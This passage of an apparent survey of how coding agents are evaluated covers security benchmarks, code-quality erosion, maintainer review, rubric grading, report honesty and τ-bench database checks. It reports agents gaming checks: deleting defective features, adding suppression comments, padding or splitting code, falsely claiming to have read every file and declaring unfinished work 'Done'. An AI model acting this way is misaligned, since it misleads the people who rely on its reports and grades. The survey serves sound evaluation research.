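An evaluator can avoid much of the guesswork in a security scan by running the code and attacking it. Three benchmarks from 2025 do this, but they first test whether the code works, because a program that does nothing would also withstand the attacks.

CWEval has 119 tasks in five programming languages, and each task is to write a single function. Its security tests run the function on a malicious input and check, for instance, whether the function exceeds a time limit or reads memory that it shouldn't. Every task comes with two working reference solutions, one secure and one insecure, and the tests must distinguish between them.

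*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) has a model write a complete server application, then attacks it through its public interface. One task is a calculator, which is easiest to write by passing the user's text to Python's `eval` function. `eval` handles `2 + 3` correctly but also runs any program the user types.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, which tests agents on 186 features in real projects. The researchers found features that a programmer had first written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature, asked the agent to write it again and ran the tests from the fix. They also reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended on how the original fix worked, a common problem in SWE-bench's tests.

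| Benchmark | What the model or agent writes | Share of working code that was insecure |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One function | 38% for GPT-4o |
| BaxBench | A server application | About half, across 11 models |
| SusVibes | A feature in a large project | 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent scaffold |

These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because the benchmark builders chose tasks where security mistakes are easy to make. SusVibes uses only features that a person had already implemented with a security flaw. The agent tested on it solved 57% of the tasks but only 11.8% securely, and telling it which type of weakness to avoid raised the share solved securely to only 15.1%.

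Newer models write secure code more often. Santos de Moura and colleagues reran CWEval on 32 models in 2026 and report the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. The gap fell only from 31 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this understates the progress because the newer model also wrote many more working programs. The share of working programs that were insecure fell from about 45% to 30%. Among the newest flagship models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest gap, at 13 points.

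Some weaknesses have hardly improved in any family of models. One is writing a user's text to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Others have come back, such as treating a user's search text as a pattern with special symbols, which recent models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek do more often. An attacker can then write a pattern that takes so long to process that the program hangs. Upgrading to a newer model is therefore a reason to repeat the security tests.

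Unlike a scanner's warning, a successful attack proves that the code is insecure. But code that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others, so the true rates of insecure code on these tasks may be higher. Static analysis has an advantage here because it can consider paths through the code that no test takes. Vero and colleagues graded with attacks rather than scanners, but they used a commercial scanner to help them find attacks to try.

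Attack tests can also catch flaws that a scanner would probably miss. In one SusVibes task, an agent rewrote Django's password-checking function. For some accounts, the new version returned immediately, skipping the usual slow calculation, so an attacker could use response times to find out which usernames exist. A scanner that looks for untrusted text reaching a dangerous command would find no such path here.

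### Code that gets worse with every change

Complexity and duplication matter mostly because someone will have to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents extend their own code. Each of the 36 problems has three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files and must later support other languages, so an agent that designed everything around Python has to rewrite much of its code.

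The benchmark scores the code in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code. *Erosion* measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It first gives each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 16 and 100 lines, and two functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200, or 80%.

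No agent solved any problem from start to finish, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the stages. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks and never moved the shared code into its own function.

Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the measure is likely to detect agents' bad habits more often than people's. Their finding that agents' code erodes five times as fast is weaker still, because it compares one stage, which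 adds a whole feature, with one human commit, which may change only a few lines.

With instructions to avoid wordy and overbuilt code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human projects, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.3 Codex wrote cleaner code with these instructions and passed as many stages as before. But anyone who compared the GPT-5.5 results only on quality scores would have picked the instructed version, which passed fewer stages.

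### Clearing the warning without fixing the code

An agent that can see an analyzer's warnings, or a developer who is training one to avoid them, can improve the score in several ways that leave the code no better:

- **Suppression comments.** Most analyzers ignore a line that carries a special comment, such as `# noqa` in Python or `//NOSONAR` for SonarQube.
- **Catch-all types.** If the query function promised to return `Any` instead of `str`, the type checker would accept it. The function would still return a list to code that expects text.
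- **Padding.** Ten warnings in 1,000 lines is a density of 10. Another 1,000 lines of pointless but tidy code halves it.
- **Splitting.** A function with 15 decisions has a complexity of 16. Cut in two, it becomes one function of 8 and one of 9. The total goes up slightly, but both are below SlopCodeBench's cutoff, so they add nothing to erosion. This is an improvement if each half does a distinct job, but not if they are just "part one" and "part two".

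Some suppressions are legitimate, since analyzers raise false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is real, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. The agent prefers suppression comments that cover one line, because a suppression for a whole class can also hide warnings about code added later. An evaluator can remove suppression comments before the scan and have a person review any that the agent added. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) removes them before scanning and comparing tidy and messy versions of a project.

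Agents can also delete the code that causes the problem. Wynter asked agents to review a change that added a feature and to fix anything wrong with it. In 44 of 125 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 removed the defect by deleting a file that the change had added, or by emptying or undoing it. A grader that checked only whether the defect was gone would have given Fable a score of 80% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 72%. When only repairs that compiled and kept the feature were counted, the two scored about the same, at 45% and 46%.

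CodeAssure can report such deletions to the agent as a new problem. Without this check, Fable deleted the feature in 17 of 125 runs even when it had the checker's warnings, and with the check it never did. Some agents made smaller deletions that the check missed. In 21 Python repairs across the study, the agent kept the file but removed the validation step the change was meant to add.

A developer can make a similar mistake in training. Researchers trained a version of CodeLlama to write safer code, and it seemed to become much safer with no loss of ability, but they had measured security on one benchmark and ability on another. Peng and colleagues measured security and ability on the same tasks for both models. Given ten attempts, the original model produced working code on 69% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 41%. For the retrained model, the figures were 34% and 18%.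 It may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all.

### The same code with a different tool

Unlike an LLM judge of code quality, a static analyzer is guaranteed to give the same report every time it runs on the same code, provided that its version, its rules and the installed packages stay the same. Changing any of these can change the score a great deal, and so can switching to another analyzer. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) scanned ten projects built with Cursor and found 1,305 design issues with CodeScene and 3,193 with SonarQube.

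Verbosity scores for the same model can differ even within one benchmark. The SlopCodeBench paper reports a verbosity of 0.32 for GPT-5.5, while the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists 0.269. The cost and erosion figures match, so these are probably the same runs scored with a different version of the verbosity rules. The difference is almost half as large as the effect of telling the model to write cleaner code. Static analysis results also depend on the surrounding code. CyberSecEval, an older security benchmark, consists of code that its analyzer had flagged as vulnerable, but Peng and colleagues could reproduce only 562 of the 1,916 warnings because the benchmark supplies fragments that are hard for the analyzer to process.

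A result can stay the same across versions of an analyzer and still be meaningless. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran three releases of the analyzer Infer on a program with a known vulnerability. The total number of warnings varied widely, but each release got credit for the same two relevant findings. Both were about a value that the program stored but never used, and the eventual security fix was in a different file.

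### When a warning should block a patch

A warning should block a patch if the rule is almost never wrong, the patch introduced the problem and there is no good reason to write the code that way. A failed build and a call with the wrong number of arguments both qualify. Inserting a visitor's text directly into a database query is also a good candidate, since the safe version is just as short. Projects can add their own rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which. In Wynter's study, three of the defects that Rust's build tools caught were forbidden dependencies of this kind, which created a cycle that made the build fail.

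In a benchmark, a false alarm that blocks a patch has the same effect as an overly strict test. Evaluators should therefore run every blocking rule on the reference patch first, and confirm security warnings with an attack where they can. They also need to match warnings between the old and new versions of the code, so that they don't blame the agent for old problems. This matching is difficult because most tools identify a warning by its line number, and edits higher up in the file can change that number. *A Study of Static Warning Cascading Tools* (2023) compares programs that do this matching.

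Complexity, duplication and warning density should only inform a reviewer. Cynthia and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on maintainability alongside the tests, but an agent can meet a hard limit by splitting a function in two, and a long function is sometimes the clearest way to do a job. A reviewer who sees that a function has grown from 38 lines to 240 can decide whether it needs restructuring.

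Neither the reviewer nor the agent should give much weight to the absence of warnings. In one of Wynter's tasks, a change had broken four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed all four in every run without the checker, but with the checker's report, in four of five runs it fixed only the reported call.

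## Human review of agents' code and reports

Someone usually reads a change before a software project accepts it. A reviewer can judge things that tests and analyzers mostly can't, such as whether the fix belongs in this part of the program and whether the next programmer will understand it. Review also shows more directly than any test whether the project would use the code, which is what matters in practice. But review costs far more than running tests, and reviewers often disagree.

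### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026 METR published a study of how project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, judge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

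METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project and asked a maintainer to accept it or request changes, as in ordinary work. It didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from models. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore treats 68% as full marks and divides the agent's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. If 74% of the same agent's patches pass the tests, the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 40 points before the adjustment and 24 points after it.

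The real average gap was also about 24 percentage points after the adjustment, and 35 before it. These figures imply that across the five models, about 58% of patches passed the tests and 23% were accepted, or 33% after the adjustment. METR also recalculated how long a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete half the time. It got about 50 minutes when counting patches that passed the tests as successes, and about 8 minutes when counting only those that were accepted. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

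For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- The patch didn't solve the issue or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example wordy or against the project's conventions.

Reviewers gave the first two reasons even for patches that had passed the tests, which fits the low-coverage tests that other researchers found in the same benchmark. The mix of reasons also shows progress that the acceptance rate doesn't capture. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were on code quality alone, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often failed the tests. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

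METR also asked whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate acceptance, but not that the gap is growing.

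### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. The most recent model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, and all the patches came from one scaffold.

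Some of the conditions favored the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally expect a contributor to include them, and removed stray debugging files from the patches. The changes were also small, which gave the maintainers less to object to. The reference patches averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study in which METR's own staff judged one model's work on 18 tasks.

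METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When it checked 27 tasks, it found one where a maintainer would accept a patch that had failed the tests. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than that. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

### Why reviewers rejected merged patches

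All 47 reference patches had already passed review, so in principle the maintainers should have accepted them all. They may have had good reasons for some of the rejections, since the issues were old and a project's standards can change. They also didn't have the automated checks they would normally rely on.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The reference patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%, which suggests that the maintainers mostly disagreed with the original decisions over details. METR then recalculated the results, counting any patch rated above 80% as a success. The agents' scores were still about half of their test scores, so strictness about details doesn't explain the gap.

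A single verdict is still weak evidence about a patch, and a majority vote among three reviewers would be only somewhat better. If each reviewer independently had a 68% chance of accepting a good patch, a majority would accept it 76% of the time.

The study can't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. Two maintainers reviewed scikit-learn patches, but METR divided the patches between them. Only one reviewed pytest patches. The share of pytest patches that passed the tests was 43 points higher than the share the maintainer accepted, compared with a gap of 18 points for scikit-learn. Either the agents wrote worse patches for pytest or its maintainer was stricter. If both scikit-learn maintainers had reviewed even 50 of the same patches, METR could have measured their agreement directly.

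The baseline is also uncertain, and METR's error margins don't account for this. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The average gap of 24 points would shrink to about 16 if the rate were 55% and grow to about 29 if it were 80%.

### Turning a maintainer's standards into a rubric

Four people can't review every new model's patches, so Cognition had maintainers write down their standards once for programs and language models to apply repeatedly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, which came out in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

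| What a reviewer would want to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the agent's function names |
| Does everything else still work? | Commands that build the project and run its existing checks |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | They have to fail on the original, broken code |
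| Does the patch leave unrelated code alone? | Limits on which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model's opinion |
| Is the code readable and in the project's style? | An LLM judge follows the maintainer's written criteria |

Adapting the tests would solve the pylint problem, where a correct patch fails because it gives a function a different name from the one the tests expect. But a model that rewrites tests to fit a patch could also remove the check that would have exposed a bug.

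Each maintainer marks some criteria as *blockers*, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. The other criteria carry weights. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, a patch that meets criteria worth 70% of the total weight scores 70.

A task from jsonschema, a C++ project, shows how much that choice matters. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error, and use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text, but if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

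The maintainer's objection is fair, and the rubric treats it as a blocker, so the patch gets zero. In a real review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the agent would fix the problem in a minute. The instructions also don't say how to handle multi-line warnings. Lu and colleagues deliberately keep instructions short so that agents have to infer what a maintainer expects, as a human contributor would. That is reasonable to measure, but it makes it hard to tell a high standard from an overly strict test.

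To check a rubric, its author tries to get a passing score with a wrong or unfinished solution, as a lazy programmer might, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author must also write four solutions of different quality and confirm that the rubric spreads out their scores. Other reviewers then go over the whole task. These checks test a rubric much more thoroughly than running the reference patch alone, but METR's baseline suggests another check, in which a second maintainer from the same project could review a sample of patches without seeing the rubric, to measure how often the verdicts match.

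In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on each of the benchmark's three nested sets: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50. An announcement could truthfully describe the model as close to completing the benchmark or as having barely started it, depending on which tasks it cited.

Cognition has a commercial interest in what counts as good agent work, and one of the scaffolds it uses to test models is its own agent, Devin. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check them. In one part of its post, Cognition reports that the benchmark has 81% fewer false positives (wrong patches that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. In another, it reports 81% fewer grading errors, including correct patches that fail, so it isn't clear which it measured.

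FrontierCode 1.1 addresses copied fixes by giving a run zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, labels this one "Not enough info" rather than verified or flawed. By October the best score on the hardest 100 tasks had reached 54.6, as LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* table shows. That score isn't directly comparable with June's 34.3 because version 1.1 has a stricter rule on internet use, though the rule should have lowered scores.

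### Judging agents like employees

Epoch AI grades agents' work by hand, using the standards it applies to its own staff. In an October trial, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It attempted each task once, without human help.

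Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this is a failing grade, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The rubric items they missed may also be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader who only checked whether the report contained a key finding might have given it credit.

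Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. When analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

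The 17-point difference suggests that the index misses something Epoch values in its own work, perhaps judgment on open-ended tasks. But if the November trial was as small as October's, changing one task from complete failure to complete success would raise a model's average by nine points. With one attempt per task, chance could account for much of the difference. The trial also reflects what one research group wants from its staff, and a software company might rank the two models in the opposite order.

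No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch drops tasks that models can already do. Before the October results, it removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps the trial useful for finding what agents still can't do, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work they can take over.

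Hand grading is expensive, but replacing human graders with an LLM can inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an LLM judge that opened agents' work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted the judge to match the 3.3% acceptance rate that people gave four older models, but when they used it on two newer models, it accepted far too much of their work. The same page also shows that appearances are a poor guide to quality. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model itself looked much worse.

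### Checking what the agent says it did

Someone who delegates work to an agent often reads only its final report. In a code review or an audit, the report is the work, so an evaluator has to check whether it is true. OverclaimBench (Smyth and colleagues) does this by comparing the report with the transcript. Most agents in that study skipped files and hid this.

There are five review jobs, among them a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team based on 519 documents. The agent must deliver a one-page brief and state what its review covered. All the files fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once, so an agent has no technical excuse for skipping any. The grading works as follows:

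1. A program finds every line that appears in only one file.
2. A file counts as read if at least one of its unique lines appears in the results of the agent's tool calls. Files that a subagent (a helper agent that the main one starts) read also count.
3. If the agent missed any file, an LLM judge sees the report and the list of missed files. It decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed to have read everything.

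Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models 20 times each on every job in the benchmark, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
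| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok rarely made a false claim, but its reports usually didn't mention the files it had missed. Opus 5 missed files in 61 trials and never simply omitted this from its report, but in 36 of those trials it falsely claimed full coverage. Ranking the models on false claims alone would make Grok look much better than Opus 5, although Grok's reports misled the reader in 62 trials and Opus 5's in 36.

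These rates probably don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have made the results worse for Claude models. Leaving out one file of 519 is also less serious than inventing a whole review, but false claims were about as common among agents that had read less than a tenth of the material as among those that had read nearly all of it.

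Each job also contains between one and four planted defects, such as a disabled response to a fraud alarm. Agents that read every file missed 32% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed 58%. Agents that admitted they hadn't missed 77%, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot. Evaluators therefore have to score honest reporting and thorough work separately.

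A model that has read a file may not have checked it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with a faulty proof, it sometimes approved the proof after restating the bad step in its correct form. In its reports approving the proof, the model also claimed that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one.

### More helpers, fewer gaps

In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 trials, requiring agents to use subagents raised the share of planted defects they reported from 50% to 70%. Smyth and colleagues emphasize that reporting didn't become more honest, since the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%. But a user would still be better off with the subagents, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 per 600 trials, which reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183.

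A developer could raise the coverage score without improving the agent by having it run a single search command that prints the first line of every file, because one line is enough for a file to count as read. Even without any attempt to game the measure, in 18% of the trials with full coverage the agent had read less than half of the lines. An agent could also end every report with a vague warning that it may have missed something. The planted defects are the best protection against both tricks, since an agent almost never reports a defect if it hasn't read the relevant lines.

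### When "done" is wrong

Claims about finished coding work are harder to check than claims about reading, because the transcript may show a lot of real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69% of the unfaithful claims it examines overstate what the work achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to a new branch of the main project, while the pull request it was supposed to update drew on the contributor's own copy, so the pull request hadn't changed.

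Reports of failure seem more trustworthy than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was contradicted. One builder, GPT-5.6 Sol, vouched for a program that differed from every version it had run. A reviewer with limited time should start with the reports that claim success and check whether the agent ran the final version of the code.

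Severe misrepresentation of success is much less common in ordinary use than in OverclaimBench. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found it in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 2% leaves out milder cases and many ordinary sessions are short enough for an agent to finish. But even at that rate, an agent that handles 100 jobs a week would severely misrepresent its success in about two of them.

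## Grading conversations by what the agent changed

An agent's claim of success is easier to check when its work leaves a record, such as a refund in a company's database. An *end-state check* compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one a correct agent would have left. The check works across different conversations because the agent can word its replies in any way and look things up in any order. But it doesn't assess how the agent reached that state, and someone has to work out the correct one in advance.

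### One τ-bench task

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each domain has a database, tools that read or change it, and a written policy for the agent. The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The retail policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order.

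In one retail task, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis, following instructions that the agent can't see. Mei wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Mei wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. A correct conversation goes like this:

1. Mei explains the two requests, and the agent looks up the order.
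2. The agent sees from the policy that it can process the return or the exchange, but not both.
3. It tells Mei that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Mei chooses the return and confirms it. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and Mei's credit card.
5. The simulated user sends a stop signal, and the harness calculates the reward.

The reward is a product of two factors, each either 0 or 1:

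*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text, in this case "54.04" and "41.64".

| What the agent does | Database | Replies | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
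| Gives both amounts but exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle without waiting for Mei to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last agent breaks the policy and still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. The text search also doesn't check meaning, so an agent that swapped the two amounts would pass it. Mei would then probably choose the exchange, and the database check would catch the mistake, but only because Mei's choice depends on the amounts.

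A pass can also be weak evidence that the agent follows the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so the model was solving most of those tasks with common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules about baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A company could run the same comparison to test whether an agent follows the company's policy.

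### When the customer has to act too

In technical support, the customer has to do some of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has tools for operating a mock phone. The agent can change the customer's account but can't operate the phone, so it has to ask the user to do things like check the status bar or turn off airplane mode.

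A program builds the telecom tasks by combining small functions. One function creates a fault, such as turning airplane mode on, another fixes it, and a third tests whether the phone has service again. The combinations give 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirms that each problem persists until every step of the fix is complete, so an agent that does nothing shouldn't pass.

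The telecom grader uses only these final tests and doesn't compare the whole database, so an agent can fix the phone in any way that works. But if the agent also changed the customer's plan by mistake, it would still pass unless one of the tests covered the plan. Comparing the whole database would catch that mistake, but it would also reject a valid solution that left the records slightly different.

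Working through another person made the tasks much harder for 2025 models. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher, and o4-mini 25 points higher, when the agent controlled the phone itself. But recent models have nearly solved the telecom domain. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 98% for two models with downloadable weights.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) ran 278 of the tasks as simulated phone calls. The database check stays the same, so the scores are comparable with those for text. A language model replaces the text search, because an agent can say an amount aloud in several ways. GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks in text. Three voice agents passed 31–51% with clear audio, and 26–38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

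Sierra identifies authentication as the main bottleneck for voice agents, since an agent that mishears a name or email address can't find the account. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79–90% of the failures to the agent. Sierra reports that the best voice agent score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

### More than one right answer

Comparing whole databases works only if each task has a single correct ending. Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for the simulated user, ran an agent and refined the wording until they could find no ambiguity. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

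A capable agent can still find an outcome that nobody expected. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, failed an airline task because it used a loophole that helped the customer. Whether that was unfair depends on what the airline wanted. For example, a policy might ban changes to the cheapest tickets but let customers upgrade to a class that permits changes. If the airline is happy to sell the upgrade, the task has two right answers and the grader accepts only one. If the airline meant to ban such changes altogether, the agent has exploited careless wording, and the airline may well want to count that as a failure. The database doesn't show what the airline intended, so someone has to read the transcript and decide what the policy should have said.

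Ordinary ambiguity probably causes more wrong grades than clever loopholes do. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail trials and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the user's instructions, which they then fixed. Barres lists a later version, τ³-Bench, as released in March 2026 with more than 75 task fixes from the community, some of which removed incorrect expected actions and impossible constraints.

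Yano and colleagues found more faults when they adapted the benchmark for Japanese. They checked the airline and retail tasks by hand and with test runs, and about 10% were still invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't give enough information to choose between them. The agent has to guess, and it passes only if it picks the card in the reference solution.

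They repaired six airline tasks and twelve retail tasks. On the six airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate rose from 27.8% in the English original to 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. The change of language can't explain this, because on the airline tasks that needed no repair, the model's pass rate fell from 95.1% in English to 85.4% in Japanese. Several weaker models gained nothing from the repairs. As with CORE-Bench, a faulty task affects an agent's score less when the agent would have failed it anyway.

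These faults make the benchmark look less solved than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3% on the English airline tasks, but the published figures imply that 13 of its 19 failures were on the six invalid tasks. A new model could gain several points on those tasks by guessing the right cards.

### Credit for doing nothing

When the right outcome is no change, an end-state check can also pass an agent that does nothing. This is how the agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that it beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this problem.

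In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required reply is text copied from the database. An agent that pasted the entire database into its reply would pass these tasks too.

Zhu and colleagues built a checklist for such problems, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, around two conditions:

- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test.
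- *Outcome validity*: a pass from the grader really means that the agent solved the task.

A wrong patch that passes weak tests is a failure of outcome validity. The do-nothing result counts as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without knowing anything about ticket rules. In their detailed assessment, however, Zhu and colleagues mark τ-bench down for it under outcome validity. An evaluator could fix the problem by replacing the task or by requiring the agent to explain why it can't make the change. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

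Under the checklist, developers should also publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. τ-bench's developers hadn't done this, and that score makes a big difference to how other agents' results are interpreted. Suppose an agent scores 60% on the original airline tasks. If it earned 38 of those percentage points by leaving the database alone, it passed only 22 of every 62 tasks that required more than that, or 35%. The true rate could be higher, since the agent may have wrongly made changes on some of the impossible tasks and passed more of the rest.

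### Empty replies that disappeared from the score

In the version that Yano and colleagues examined, the harness treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical errors. It retried up to three times and then left the trial out of the score.

This helped models that often made such errors. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with an empty response, yet it scored 93.3%, the highest of the eleven models compared. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted these errors as failures, Qwen3.5-4B's score dropped to 28.7%. Strong models' scores changed much less. Some went up, which must be chance because the stricter rule can only lower a score.

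Excluding a trial is reasonable if a server crashed, but a model's bad output should count against it. Publishing the number of excluded trials would have exposed the problem immediately. Counting bad output against the model still doesn't solve the do-nothing problem, because an agent that refused every request would leave the database unchanged.

The agent's scaffold can also invalidate a result even when the scoring is sound. In December 2025, Princeton removed one scaffold's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples the scaffold gave to models included test tasks.

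### Checking replies, steps and records together

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, try to close the gaps by checking more of what the agent does. Their benchmark comes from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, and has 555 tasks in nine areas of business. It uses six kinds of check:

| Check | Question for a refund task |
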